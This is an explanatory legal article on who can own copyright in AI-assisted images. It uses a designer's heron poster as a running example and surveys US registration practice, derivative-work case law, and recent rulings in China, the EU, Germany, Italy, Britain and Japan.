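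A designer who uploads her own work should keep a dated copy of it exactly as she uploaded it. Comparing that copy with the output shows what remained perceptible. She should also save the first output before retouching it, and make her own changes on separate layers so that anyone can switch them on and off. If she builds up a picture by inpainting, she also needs the intermediate versions or a screen recording. She doesn't have to submit any of this with the application, but an examiner or a defendant's lawyer may ask for it later.

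### A sample claim for version 4

Despite the *Rose Enigma* registration, the designer may be unable to register her winter scene because she has been selling prints of the heron poster it is based on. Those sales make the poster previously published material, which an applicant cannot claim again in a later version. If she excludes the poster for that reason and the snow because AI generated it, nothing remains to register. *Rose Enigma* did not raise this problem, because Kashtanova registered it as an unpublished work.

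She should therefore register the poster itself. She drew it alone and without AI, so she can use the cheaper Single Application and has nothing to disclaim. That registration covers her heron wherever it appears, including under the snow.

A separate claim to version 4 makes sense if she had neither published nor registered the poster before making the winter scene, or if she adds something new by hand, such as a fox crossing the ice. The entries might then read as follows.

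| Field | Poster never published or registered | Poster already on sale, fox added by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Author Created | 2-D artwork: drawing of a heron, reeds and half sun | 2-D artwork: drawing of a fox |
| Material Excluded | Snow, ice and winter light generated by artificial intelligence | Previously published heron poster; snow, ice and winter light generated by artificial intelligence |
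| New Material Included | Drawing of a heron, reeds and half sun | Drawing of a fox |
| Note to CO | I drew the picture by hand and uploaded it to an AI image tool. I can supply the original drawing. | I drew the fox by hand after the AI tool had produced the winter scene. |

If she has already registered the poster, she should also give its registration number. Neither version claims the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the parts, because a drawing and a layer of snow are only about two elements, which the Office would probably consider too few. She could add that claim if she had placed each snowdrift, icicle and bare branch separately by inpainting and kept the files to prove it.

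## Whether changes to someone else's design can be owned

The designer in version 4 reworked her own poster. Someone who reworks another person's design has a copyright in the changes only if the changes are original, they come from a person rather than the machine, and the use of the earlier design was lawful. The rival in version 1 chose the two new colours himself, but the change is not original and he had no right to use the poster. Other reworkings are harder to decide, partly because an instruction that satisfies one requirement often makes another harder to meet.

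### When a change of colour is original

The federal regulation *Material not subject to copyright*, in the eCFR, bars the Copyright Office from accepting applications for "mere variations of typographic ornamentation, lettering or coloring", which it groups with slogans and lists of ingredients. A section of the U.S. Copyright Office's Compendium applies this rule to colour in visual art. Adding or changing a few colours is not enough for registration, and neither is combining colours that people expect to see together. It makes no difference whether the applicant used a brush or a computer, or whether the new version sells better.

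This rule clearly covers Version 1, because the rival swapped two colours for two others. The rule also applies to the designer. If she issues the heron poster in four more colour schemes, she keeps the copyright in her drawing but gains no new copyright in any of the colour schemes.

The U.S. Copyright Office made an exception in 1987 for old films. Several companies had tried to register colour versions of ten black-and-white films and one television programme. The Office held the applications back and published a notice asking the public how the process worked. In the notice, it described the colouring as "largely computer directed" once the colourists had made certain initial decisions. Many of the 46 comments it received dealt only with whether the results looked good. The Los Angeles Times' *Ruling on Colorizing a Blow to Directors* quotes the director Woody Allen, who thought it unfair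 to take somebody's work, "color it and take it as your own".

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration for Colorized Versions of Black and White Motion Pictures* (1987) describes how companies coloured these films. They copied a clean print to videotape, divided it into scenes and drew up a colour plan. An artist coloured key frames by hand on a graphics tablet, and a computer then coloured the frames in between, adjusting for changes in brightness. People reviewed and corrected each scene. One company said it chose 4,096 colours for each film and 64 for each scene.

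The Office agreed to register some of these films but called the decision "a close, narrow one". It set these conditions:

- People must make numerous colour selections from an extensive range.
- The colours they add must amount to more than a trivial variation.
- The overall appearance of the film must change, so colouring a few frames or improving the colour of an existing colour film is not enough.
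- Removing colour does not count.

It also confirmed the old rule against mere variations of colouring.

The copyright covers only the selection of colours. The Office refused to credit the companies with arranging the colours, because the black-and-white film already determined where each one would go. The outline of the heron on a recoloured poster likewise determines where the crimson stops, so anyone who recolours the poster can claim at most the choice of colours. Two colours are too few, and the Office has never said how many would be enough for a still picture.

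The Office limited the decision to the technology of the time. It said it might reconsider if computers came to play a more dominant part in selecting the colours, as they do when someone gives an AI tool a one-line instruction.

### How much a reworking must add

Changes other than colour must also be more than trivial. The Second Circuit's leading decision concerns a toy Uncle Sam money bank made of cast iron, whose design dated from 1886 and was in the public domain. Jeffrey Snyder took one to Hong Kong and had a plastic version made. The new bank was nine inches tall instead of eleven. Uncle Sam and his umbrella were moulded in one piece, and the eagle on the base held leaves instead of arrows, which did not come out well in plastic at that size. Snyder registered the plastic bank as a sculpture. US Customs then began holding up a competitor's banks, including cast-iron ones, according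 to the competitor.

In *L. Batlin & Son, Inc. v. Jeffrey Snyder* (1976), Judge Oakes wrote for six of the nine judges that the differences were trivial and the copyright was probably invalid. He warned that protecting minuscule variations would put "a weapon for harassment" into the hands of people who copy public-domain works. The three dissenters would have required only minimal variation and thought the newly sculpted mould and the many small differences together met that standard.

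Oakes left open whether great artistic skill could make up for a lack of variation. An earlier court had protected an exact smaller copy of Rodin's sculpture *The Hand of God* because making it took an extremely skilled sculptor many hours. That possibility has nearly disappeared since the Supreme Court rejected effort as a basis for copyright in 1991. When Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, ruled on digital models of Toyota's vehicles, he doubted that the Rodin decision was still good law.

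Meshwerks, which made the models, covered each vehicle with a grid of tape and measured the points where the lines crossed. Its staff then adjusted the resulting wire-frame image by hand. The work took 80 to 100 hours per vehicle, and the company said about 90 per cent of the data points came from the manual stage. In *Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc*, Gorsuch (2008) held that the models had no copyright. They showed the vehicles with no background, lighting or chosen angle, and the vehicles' appearance came from Toyota's designers. Courts "look only at the final product, not the process", he wrote, and moving an object from three dimensions to two does not make the result original. The company's aim of copying accurately also counted against it.

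A person who spends a week tracing the heron poster into a clean vector file therefore gets no copyright in the file. The same goes for someone who uses AI to enlarge the poster faithfully for a billboard.

A faithful picture can still qualify if its maker chose how to show the subject. Daniel Schrock photographed toy trains for Learning Curve, which made them under licence from the owner of the *Thomas & Friends* characters and kept using his photographs after it stopped hiring him. In *Daniel Schrock v. Learning Curve International*, Judge Sykes (2009) found that his choices of angle, perspective and lighting made the pictures just original enough for copyright. The Toyota models were also accurate images of a product for use in advertising, but nothing in them reflected a choice about how to present the cars.

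Sykes also had to deal with an older and stricter decision from her own court, the Seventh Circuit. The Bradford Exchange, a seller of collectors' plates, had invited artists to paint Judy Garland as Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, using photographs from the film. Jorie Gracen won the competition but refused the contract, so the company gave her painting to another artist, who said he was told to "clean it up". When Gracen sued, Judge Posner (1983) held in *Gracen v. Bradford Exchange* that she had no copyright because a derivative work must be "substantially different" from its source.

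Posner worried about the difficulty of proving copying. He imagined two artists who each paint a slightly altered *Mona Lisa*. If the first sues the second, a court can hardly tell whether the second copied the first or copied Leonardo. A rule that readily protected slight changes would let the first person to rework a picture harass everyone who reworked it later.

AI tools make that worry more serious, since two strangers can upload the same old poster, type the same three words and get very similar pictures. But Sykes found no basis in the Copyright Act for holding derivative works to a higher standard of originality. The new work needs only enough non-trivial variation to distinguish it from the old one in some meaningful way. One of her examples was an illustration of Paddington Bear in which many minor changes together gave the bear a "different, cleaner look". The protection is correspondingly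 thin, but it covered Schrock because the company had used his photographs outright.

Her approach is the better guide because it deals with Posner's problem by limiting what the copyright covers instead of denying copyright altogether. A painter who redoes the heron poster by hand, with visible brushwork and new shading, should meet her standard easily. The rival's difficulty with the surface of version 2 is that no person painted it, since it would probably meet her standard otherwise.

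### Who chose the colours

Suppose someone uploads the heron poster and types "make it autumnal". The tool turns the reeds rust and the sky amber, and it may use hundreds of tones where the designer used two flat colours. The change may be more than a mere variation, but the user supplied only the idea of a season and chose none of the tones. He therefore fails the first condition of the 1987 decision, that people make the selections. The Office took a similar view of *SURYAST*, whose applicant had picked a style image and a number for its strength.

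Another user divides the poster into twelve areas and gives the tool an exact colour value for each. If the tool fills them as instructed, the user chose the colours and the tool did little more than apply them. But twelve flat colours inside somebody else's outlines probably count as a mere variation, which would not give him copyright in the change.

A recolouring can be owned only if it uses many colours and a person chose them. A user who built the sky from forty graded bands and tinted sixty reeds separately, setting every value himself, would have made a hundred selections. He would have a respectable argument under the 1987 decision, but he could not be confident of winning, because the companies in 1987 were choosing thousands of colours for a whole film.

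Many people will work between these extremes, asking the tool for a palette and then adjusting it. Only the values a person set or changed are clearly that person's choices. A user who accepts all twelve suggestions has done much the same as someone who picks one output from several, which the U.S. Copyright Office does not regard as authorship. Anyone who wants to claim the adjustments can document them by saving both the suggested palette and the final one. The Office applied the same logic to colourized films when it proposed that applicants submit the black-and-white print along with the colour version.

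An illustrator with permission to colour a children's book might colour one page by hand in several hundred tones and have AI apply the same colour scheme to the other thirty. She can argue that her selection of colours extends to the whole book, because the Copyright Office accepted colourised films for registration knowing that a computer had coloured most of the frames. Her argument is strongest for things that appear on the page she coloured, such as a coat or a house. If a whale first appears on page 20 and its colour comes from the tool, she can't claim to have chosen that colour.

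### Changes made without permission

A rival who repaints the heron poster by hand, in oils, avoids both problems because his brushwork is original and his own. But he had no permission to adapt the poster, and under section 103(a) of the Copyright Act, protection does not extend to "any part of the work in which such material ...". Whether he can own any of his changes therefore depends largely on how courts read "part".

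After seeing *Rocky III* in 1982, Timothy Anderson wrote a 31-page outline for a fourth film and took it to the studio MGM, where, he said, an executive told him that using it would mean "big bucks". Sylvester Stallone, who wrote and starred in the series, released *Rocky IV* in 1985. Anderson sued for copyright infringement, among other claims. He argued that even if he had borrowed the characters unlawfully, he still owned whatever he had added.

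In *Anderson v. Stallone*, Judge Keller (1989) ruled that no part of Anderson's outline was protected. Anderson had taken Rocky, his wife, his friends and his opponents from the earlier films and used them throughout the story. A congressional committee report on the Act seemed to help Anderson, because it stated that the bill preserved protection for parts that do not use the older work. In the report's examples, an unauthorised translation of a novel could have no copyright at all, but the owner of an anthology of poems could sue someone who copied the whole book, even if one poem was in it without permission. Keller called this language "muddled" and concluded that the general statement applied only to compilations such as the anthology, where a court can easily separate the unlawful part.

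Judge Keller also found that *Rocky IV* was not substantially similar to Anderson's outline, so Anderson would have lost the copyright claim anyway. Keller did not dismiss the contract claims, because the two sides disagreed about the terms of the deal, which determined whether Anderson had sued in time.

The Seventh Circuit went further in *Pickett v. Prince* (2000). The musician Prince had used an unpronounceable symbol as his name since 1992. According to Quimbee's *Pickett v. Prince*, Ferdinand Pickett made a guitar shaped like the symbol without permission, and Prince soon appeared in public with a similar one. Pickett sued, claiming a copyright in what he had added to the symbol. The court held that he had none, because only a work's owner, or someone with the owner's permission, may make derivative works from it. LexPlug's *Ferdinand Pickett, Cross-Appellee v. Prince* explains that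 the judges wanted to avoid endless suits among people who had adapted the same original, much as Posner had in *Gracen*.

In *Pickett v. Prince* (Northern District of Illinois, 1999), Prince counterclaimed for infringement, but a judge dismissed the counterclaims because Prince had brought them too late. Pickett still lost his own case. Someone who reworks another person's design may therefore be safe from damages for an old infringement and still own no copyright in the reworked version.

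The Seventh Circuit read section 103(a) narrowly. According to LexPlug, the court took it to concern an authorised derivative work that also contains someone else's material used without permission. For example, the designer might license a painter to rework her poster, who then copies another artist's otter into the corner. On this reading, the painter would lose protection for the part with the otter but keep it for his brushwork on the heron.

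The courts' approaches could lead to different results if the rival drew an otter of his own in the corner of version 1. The otter uses nothing from the poster, so the wording of the section seems to leave it protected. Keller's reasoning about characters that run through a story does not fit the otter well, because anyone could cut it out and print it separately. Under Pickett, however, the whole sheet is an unauthorised derivative work and the rival has no copyright in it, so he would be unwise to rely on the Act's wording in Chicago. He could avoid the question by drawing the otter on a separate sheet first, since that drawing would have its own copyright before he added it to the poster.

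None of these decisions would let him claim the oil-painted heron itself. His brushstrokes follow the designer's lines everywhere, so her material appears throughout the painting, just as Stallone's characters appeared throughout the outline.

Fair use is lawful, so someone whose adaptation is fair use can own what they added without having asked permission. The Second Circuit upheld a writer's copyright in her stage parody of the film *Point Break* for this reason in Keeling v. Hars (2015). The design magazine that mocked the heron poster by putting version 2 in a drawn gilt frame could own the frame if one of its illustrators drew it. It would not own the oil effect, because the tool produced that.

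### What a copyright in the changes covers

When the changes do qualify, section 103(b) limits the copyright to what the later author added. The earlier work keeps its own copyright, with the same owner and expiry date. In Stewart v. Abend (1990), a dispute over the short story behind Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the film owners' argument that making the film had extinguished the story owner's right to sue over it. A painter with a licence to rework the heron poster is in a similar position to the film owners. He can stop others from copying his brushwork, but his own sales of prints must stay within what his licence allows.

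Someone with permission to alter a design does not need separate permission to hold copyright in the alterations. In *Gracen*, Posner had suggested that an artist needs a licence to copyright a derivative work as well as a licence to make it, and the trial judge in Schrock's case relied on that. Sykes called the suggestion mistaken, because copyright arises automatically when the author fixes the new expression. But the parties can agree otherwise, and she sent the case back to find out whether they had. A designer who allows a client to alter her work should settle in writing who will own the alterations. Otherwise, the client's illustrator may own rights in the altered version.

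No permission is needed to alter a design in the public domain, which in the United States includes any poster published before 1931. If the heron poster dated from 1895, a person who repainted it by hand would own their brushwork, but someone who typed "make it autumnal" would still own nothing, because the tool would have determined the colours.

Even the painter could not stop others from using the old 1895 poster. The U.S. Copyright Office pointed out about films that anyone may use a public-domain original to make a different colour version, which may qualify for its own copyright. If a competitor's painted heron resembled his, the painter would have to show that the likeness came from his brushwork and not from the poster. Details he invented, such as an odd highlight on one reed, would be his best evidence.

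Restoring an old poster with AI usually gives the restorer no copyright. If the software only removes stains and sharpens lines, the result is a faithful copy, and a New York decision that Gorsuch cited denied protection to exact photographs of public-domain paintings. Nobody owns what the software generates to fill a tear, but a restorer who repaints a missing corner by hand may own the copyright in that corner.

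### Who owns what in each version

The table applies these rules to the heron poster, which is still in copyright. It also includes a version that a painter makes by hand in oils, first without the designer's permission and then with it.

| Version | Are the changes original? | Who made them? | Is the use lawful? | Who owns what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, recoloured by AI | No, two colours replace two others | The rival chose the colours and the tool applied them | No | The designer owns the drawing. Nobody owns the new colours. |
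| Version 2, AI oil painting | Probably, if a person had made them | The tool | No | The designer owns the composition and outlines. Nobody owns the brushwork. |
| Version 4, the designer's winter scene | Probably, if a person had made them | The tool | Yes | The designer owns the heron, reeds and half sun. Nobody owns the snow. |
| Painted by hand without permission | Yes | The painter | No | The designer owns the composition and outlines. The painter has no copyright in the brushwork. |
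| Painted by hand with permission | Yes | The painter | Yes | The designer owns the composition and outlines. The painter owns the brushwork, unless they agreed otherwise. |

A designer does not come to own the brushwork when someone makes a painting of her poster without permission. She has little need to own it, because anyone who prints the painting also copies her drawing, and she can sue over that. She could probably print the painting herself too, because the painter would have no copyright to assert against her, just as Pickett had none to assert against Prince. The painter still owns the physical canvas, but a court that finds infringement can order it destroyed.

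## How courts outside the United States decide

If the rival sells his prints in Munich or Shanghai, the designer can sue him there, and the court will apply its own country's copyright law to those sales. She doesn't have to register the poster first, because the Berne Convention, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, forbids registration requirements for foreign works. Like the United States, China, the European Union and Japan require a human contribution before anyone can own the copyright in an AI picture, but they differ on how much a prompt can contribute. A British statute extends copyright even to some works with no human author.

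### Prompts and proof in China

The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) is the ruling most favourable to people who write prompts. Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* reports that Li made a picture of a woman with Stable Diffusion, posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu and later found that Liu had used it as an illustration. According to China Justice Observer, Li chose initial prompts and settings, then refined the picture by adding prompts and changing settings. The court held that this process reflected Li's aesthetic choices and personal judgment, so the picture was original and Li was its author. Liu had to apologise publicly and pay 500 yuan, about $70, according to The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image*.

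The US Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image model to a client who commissions an artist. The Beijing judges rejected that comparison because a model, unlike an artist, has no will of its own, which makes it a tool like a camera. Their reasoning makes Li more likely to be the author than the software or its developers. It does not show that Li decided what the woman's face looked like, and the US Office would have refused registration on that ground.

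The Changshu People's Court, in Jiangsu province, also ruled for a Midjourney user, Lin, in a case it announced in March 2025. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the picture as half a heart floating on water in front of a city, with a reflection that completes the shape. Lin had refined it in Photoshop. An inflatables company and a property company then posted very similar pictures. Lin's copyright covered the picture but did not stop anyone from building a real inflatable half heart, because that uses only the idea.

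Another court in Jiangsu reached the opposite result on 19 March 2025. China Law Insight calls the case, Feng v. Dongshan Company, the first in which a Chinese court denied copyright to AI pictures. Feng had asked Midjourney for a children's chair shaped like a cute pink butterfly, with jelly and glass textures and a light background. According to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), she posted three of the images with her prompts, hoping to interest furniture makers. Licensing talks with one company failed, and PYMNTS reports that the defendants then used similar prompts, refined the results and manufactured chairs.

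The Zhangjiagang People's Court distinguished pictures that a person makes with AI's help from pictures that are mostly the AI's work, and put Feng's chairs in the second group. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China*, when the judge asked her to repeat the process in court, the same words produced completely different chairs. This is fair evidence that her words had not determined the design, but repeating the process is unreliable as a general test, because someone who had saved the random seed might have been able to pass it.

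Even the Beijing Internet Court now asks for more evidence. In September 2025 it publicised a case in which the claimant lost a dispute over a picture of a cat pendant. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* quotes the court's rule that claimants must "explain their creative thinking", the commands they entered and how they selected and modified the results, and must submit evidence of all this. Li had shown the judges each step, so the new rule is compatible with the 2023 ruling. But Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's decisions, so a prompter in Jiangsu cannot know whether a judge will rule as in the half heart case or as in the butterfly chair case.

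The Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai rejected a Midjourney user's claim that six sets of prompts were literary works, according to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026). The prompts were for pictures in the style of Alphonse Mucha, laid out like pages of a biological encyclopaedia on papyrus. The user sued after someone else entered identical prompts and got similar pictures, and compared the prompts to screenplays.

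### The European Union and three logos

EU copyright protects a work if it is the author's "own intellectual creation". The EU Court of Justice, whose reading of EU law binds national courts, requires the work to reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices. A shape determined entirely by technical needs or fixed rules does not qualify, and money or hard work alone is not enough. The standard is not especially high. In Painer (2011), the Court accepted that a simple portrait photograph can meet it through the photographer's choices of background, pose and lighting.

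A Munich judge applied the standard to AI-generated logos in AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026). The claimant had generated three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them onto his own. The two had argued before about whether anyone can own AI pictures. The judge suspected they were in court partly out of academic interest, but they insisted they also had a real dispute.

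The claimant's prompt for a logo of a law book floating in front of a laptop was two lines asking for something simple but unusual. The judge found no creative decision in it. The claimant put far more work into a logo of an envelope and a columned building, drafting and testing a prompt of 1,700 characters. But most of that prompt was as general as "modern, minimal, and distinctly original". It let the tool choose among waves, rays and pulsing forms, and it named one shade of blue but invited the tool to add other suitable colours. The judge compared this prompt to a written brief for a human designer.

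The third logo combined a handshake with a ringing bell. The claimant picked one of four suggestions and then gave a series of corrections. He wanted one hand darker and the other lighter, to represent diversity, and later asked for more feminine and delicate hands. The judge treated some of these instructions as repairs to the tool's mistakes and the rest as small adjustments to shapes the tool had already determined. He wrote that prompts can make someone an author only if the creative elements in them dominate the output so strongly that the whole output counts as that person's original creation.

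*Skating between human magic and machine*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, objects that this is stricter than EU law allows, because the Court of Justice held in Cofemel (2019) that one standard of originality applies to every kind of work. The objection is sound with respect to the word "dominate", since a portrait photographer's choices need not outweigh the sitter's own face for the photograph to be protected. The claimant would probably have lost anyway, because the prompt "Make the bell look more artistic" leaves every choice to the tool.

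Higher German courts have ruled similarly. In April 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf accepted that a user might become an author through very detailed settings, continual and highly specific corrections, or a creative selection among intermediate results, according to heise online's *AI images in copyright law*. The user in that case would not or could not explain his prompts, so the court treated his picture as having no author. A ruling about a hand-made artwork, OLG München's *Tatsächliche Vermutung für (Mit-)Urheberschaft bei eigenhändiger Herstellung eines Kunstwerks* (2025), also offers little support to people who claim authorship through prompting. The court presumed that the person who physically made the work was its sole author, and a bare assertion that somebody else had dictated every detail was not enough to rebut that presumption.

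A Frankfurt court has held that once a defendant presents concrete signs of AI use, the claimant must explain in detail how the work was made and which parts are human. Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright* (2026) describes the case, in which a songwriter said she had written her lyrics herself and used AI only afterwards, to turn them into a song. Her opponents produced an expert who thought the clumsy storytelling suggested that AI had written the lyrics. The songwriter gave this explanation in sworn statements and won, though an appeal is pending. The court added that any changes the AI had made to her text were adaptations that fell within her copyright.

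Someone who cannot get copyright in an AI picture may still be able to register it as a design. IPKat's *The IP protection of AI output* describes a test in which two contributors applied to register a plate that Midjourney had produced from a ten-word prompt. They stated in the application that no human had modified the plate, and the EU's intellectual property office accepted the application. The office does not check whether a design is new before registering it, so the acceptance is weak evidence that the right would survive a challenge. But design protection depends on novelty and on the overall impression the design makes, and neither requires a human author.

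### Italian brainrot

"Italian brainrot" is a group of AI-generated meme characters with mock-Italian names, including a shark in sneakers and a wooden figure with a bat. Manufacturers have put them on cards, stickers and toys, and people who say they invented some of the characters want to be paid.

*Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) summarises the first European ruling. A French rights company and two creators, from Indonesia and Brazil, asked a court in Genoa for an urgent order against a line of trading cards, figures, albums and a magazine. Italy had amended its copyright law in 2025 to protect works made with AI tools, provided they result from the author's own intellectual work. The claimants' main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session for the lead character, which lasted about 14 minutes and contained six prompts, plus a seventh whose result the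 creator discarded.

On 6 November 2026 the judge refused the order and told the claimants to pay about €8,059 towards the other side's legal costs. The judge gave the session some value as circumstantial evidence but did not accept it as a sign of authorship. An unsigned list of characters did not help the claimants. The session's brevity seems to have mattered more than it should have, because a person can draw an original cartoon in two minutes. A better reason for the result is that there were no records from the time and no sign of what the creator had decided. The ruling is provisional, and the claimants have reserved an unfair competition claim for a full trial.

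A California court is hearing a similar dispute between the company behind a hit video game and a French start-up that represents several young creators. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports that potentially many millions of dollars in revenue are at stake.

### British copyright without a human author

Under section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The Act defines such a work as one generated by a computer with no human author, and protects it for 50 years from the end of the year in which it was made. Stephen Thaler, who lost in Washington because he named a machine as the only author, would have a serious argument under this provision.

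Lawyers disagree about whether the user who types the prompt or the developer who builds and trains the model makes the arrangements for an AI picture. The only well-known decision, Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games (2006), concerned an arcade pool game. The High Court held that the programmer was the author of the pictures on the screen and that the player was not, because his input was not artistic. A person who asks for a particular picture contributes more than a player who pots a ball, so the case does not settle the question for image tools.

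Originality is the harder problem, because British courts still apply a test from EU law that a work must be the author's own intellectual creation, and a work with no human author can hardly meet it. Some lawyers conclude that section 9(3) protects almost nothing, while others think Parliament must have meant it to have some effect.

The British government decided in 2022 to keep section 9(3). In a December 2024 consultation, it said it would prefer to repeal the provision unless there was evidence of its benefits, and its March 2026 report on copyright and AI again proposed removing the protection. Parliament appears not to have acted by early December, so people who generate images in Britain can still rely on whatever protection the provision gives. Repeal would not affect works with a human author, including those made with AI's help.

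### Twenty thousand prompts in Japan

In November 2025, police in Japan's Chiba prefecture referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly using another man's AI-generated picture on a book cover without permission. The picture's maker had used Stable Diffusion and, according to Japanese newspapers, had entered more than 20,000 prompts. The referral means only that the police thought there was a case, and no judge has had to decide whether the picture qualifies as a work under copyright law.

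Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, which oversees copyright, published guidance in March 2024 that does not bind the courts. According to The Tokyo Ticker, the agency regards whatever a person creatively adds to an AI output as normally protected, and judges everything else case by case. The number of attempts does not count by itself, but studying each result and revising the instructions in response does. What the man changed between prompts therefore matters more than the figure of 20,000.

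### Mio and konektra

The most important recent infringement decision outside the United States came in December 2025, when the EU Court of Justice ruled on two furniture disputes together. A Swedish design firm had accused the retailer Mio of copying its dining tables, and the Swiss maker of the USM Haller shelving system had sued the German company konektra over matching parts and complete furniture.

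The Court told national judges to identify the creative choices in the earlier work and then ask whether the later one recognisably reproduces them. The overall impression the two objects make is a test from design law and does not decide a copyright claim. The Court also held that a work with modest creativity gets no weaker protection than a highly creative one, and that someone who independently creates something similar does not infringe.

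The rival's two best arguments in California are that his oil painting has a different feel and that the designer's copyright is thin. These arguments would therefore help him little in Europe. A European judge would disregard the general feel and ask whether her outline, slanting reeds and half sun are recognisable in his picture. Fewer of the design choices are hers because herons naturally stand that way, but those that are hers have full protection.

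### A diving dog in Düsseldorf

The Düsseldorf court applied this test four months later to an AI picture based on the work of a photographer who specialised in dogs diving for toys. A former business partner had uploaded one of her photographs to an AI tool and used image-to-image generation to produce a picture of a diving dog in an almost comical style. The photographer asked for an urgent order against the picture and lost twice.

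The lower court had called the new picture a free adaptation. Under section 23 of the German Copyright Act, a new work needs no permission if it keeps enough distance from an older one. D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* explains that the appeal judges disagreed because only a work can benefit from that rule, and the AI picture was not one. Ownership can therefore affect infringement in Germany, whereas US law treats the two separately.

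The photographer lost because the AI picture did not reproduce her creative choices. She could claim the perspective, framing, lighting and sharpness of her photograph, but not the motif of a dog reaching for a red toy under water. The dog in the AI picture had different anatomy, and the picture lacked her angle and the dynamic effect she had achieved with aperture and exposure. The tool had apparently discarded most of her choices, as image-to-image generation can at a high noise setting.

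The German ruling can be criticized for listing a photographer's choices rather narrowly. In Painer the Court of Justice had included the subject's pose, and a photographer who stages a scene may have decided much of what happens in it. Digital Camera World's *German court rules against photographer* makes a weaker objection, that the cartoon looks incredibly similar to the photograph. Two pictures can look alike because they share a subject, so the similarity does not refute the ruling. In *Copyright liability for AI-outputs*, a journal article on staged photography, Duhanic (2026) reads the ruling as allowing an AI imitation that adopts the motif without the photographer's technical execution.

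The photographer's application concerned the finished picture. Her former partner also made an exact copy of her file when he saved it in the tool, and a claim over that copy, like Alcon's against Tesla, might have had a better chance of succeeding.

The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but English judges would start from the same distinction. Shkurka (2026), in *Copyright Protects Your Choices, Not Your Subject*, cites Martin v. Kogan, in which the Court of Appeal said that taking a sufficiently general idea does not infringe and that "it is a question of degree". English courts have sometimes protected more of a photograph than the Düsseldorf judges did. In Temple Island Collections v. New English Teas (2012), a judge who said he had not found the question easy held that a tea company had infringed the copyright in a picture of a red London bus against a grey Westminster,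 although the company had taken its own photographs and arranged them differently.

### Ultraman and the companies that run the tools

Chinese courts have been quicker than American ones to hold toolmakers liable. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a website whose image generator drew Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, when users typed his name. Some pictures reproduced the character. Others kept his distinctive features and added new ones, and the court held that these infringed the right of adaptation. It ordered the company to block such prompts and pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data because the company had bought access to someone else's model rather than training its own.

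A court in Hangzhou then ruled on a platform where users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained LoRA add-ons on them and shared the add-ons. It held the platform liable for helping users infringe, rather than for infringing directly, because the platform earned money from the service and should have noticed such a famous character. The court ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the ruling in December 2024. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in Cox, "should have noticed" would not be enough for liability. The designer would gain less from the Hangzhou ruling than Ultraman's owners did, because no platform can be expected to recognise her heron until she reports it.

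In Germany, the company that runs an AI model can itself be the infringer. The Munich Regional Court decided in November 2025 that ChatGPT had memorised song lyrics from its training data and that both the model and its outputs reproduced them. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the operator is responsible for outputs that follow from simple prompts, but a user who provokes an infringing output may be responsible instead. OpenAI's appeal is pending. In July 2026 the same court prohibited the music generator Suno from copying several songs, even for training in the United States (LG München I, 2026). A publisher has also sued OpenAI over pictures of a dragon from a German children's book series, a case more directly relevant to image tools.

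The London judgment in Getty Images v. Stability AI, also from November 2025, reached the opposite conclusion on whether a model is a copy. Getty had complained about both the training of Stable Diffusion and its outputs. It dropped those claims late in the trial because of weak evidence and jurisdictional problems, according to CMS, and the judge formally dismissed them in January 2026. Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into Britain. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible can be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion is not one because it does not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about its trade marks, which had appeared as watermarks in some outputs of early versions, and got permission to appeal on the copyright point.

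The two courts had different evidence. In Munich, short prompts made the model reproduce the lyrics nearly word for word, while the London judge did not have to consider any photograph that the model could reproduce. The London judgment therefore does not assure British users that an output is safe to sell.

The EU Court of Justice may soon say more about AI outputs in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised in November 2026 that chatbots must not reproduce articles in ways that get past a paywall or undermine the publisher's investment, according to il Giornale's *Così l'AI viola il copyright degli editori* (2026). The judges often follow such advice but do not have to, and their ruling is some months away.

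### The heron poster abroad

The likely results for the four versions are close to the American ones, except in Britain.

| Version | China | European Union | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, recoloured | Infringes. The rival owns nothing. | Infringes. The rival owns nothing. |
| 2, oil painting | Infringes. The rival owns nothing without proof of creative choices. | Infringes. The rival owns nothing. | Infringes. The rival might own the painted surface. | Infringes. The rival owns nothing. |
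| 3, text only | Does not infringe. The rival owns nothing. | Does not infringe. The rival might own the picture. | Does not infringe. The rival owns nothing. |
| 4, winter scene | The designer owns her drawing, and perhaps the snow if she can prove creative choices. | The designer owns her drawing. | The designer owns her drawing and might own the snow. | The designer owns her drawing. |

Version 1 is easy to decide everywhere because it keeps the whole drawing. In its ruling on the hand-made artwork, the Munich appeal court treated changes with no creativity of their own as reproduction, and swapping two colours is such a change.

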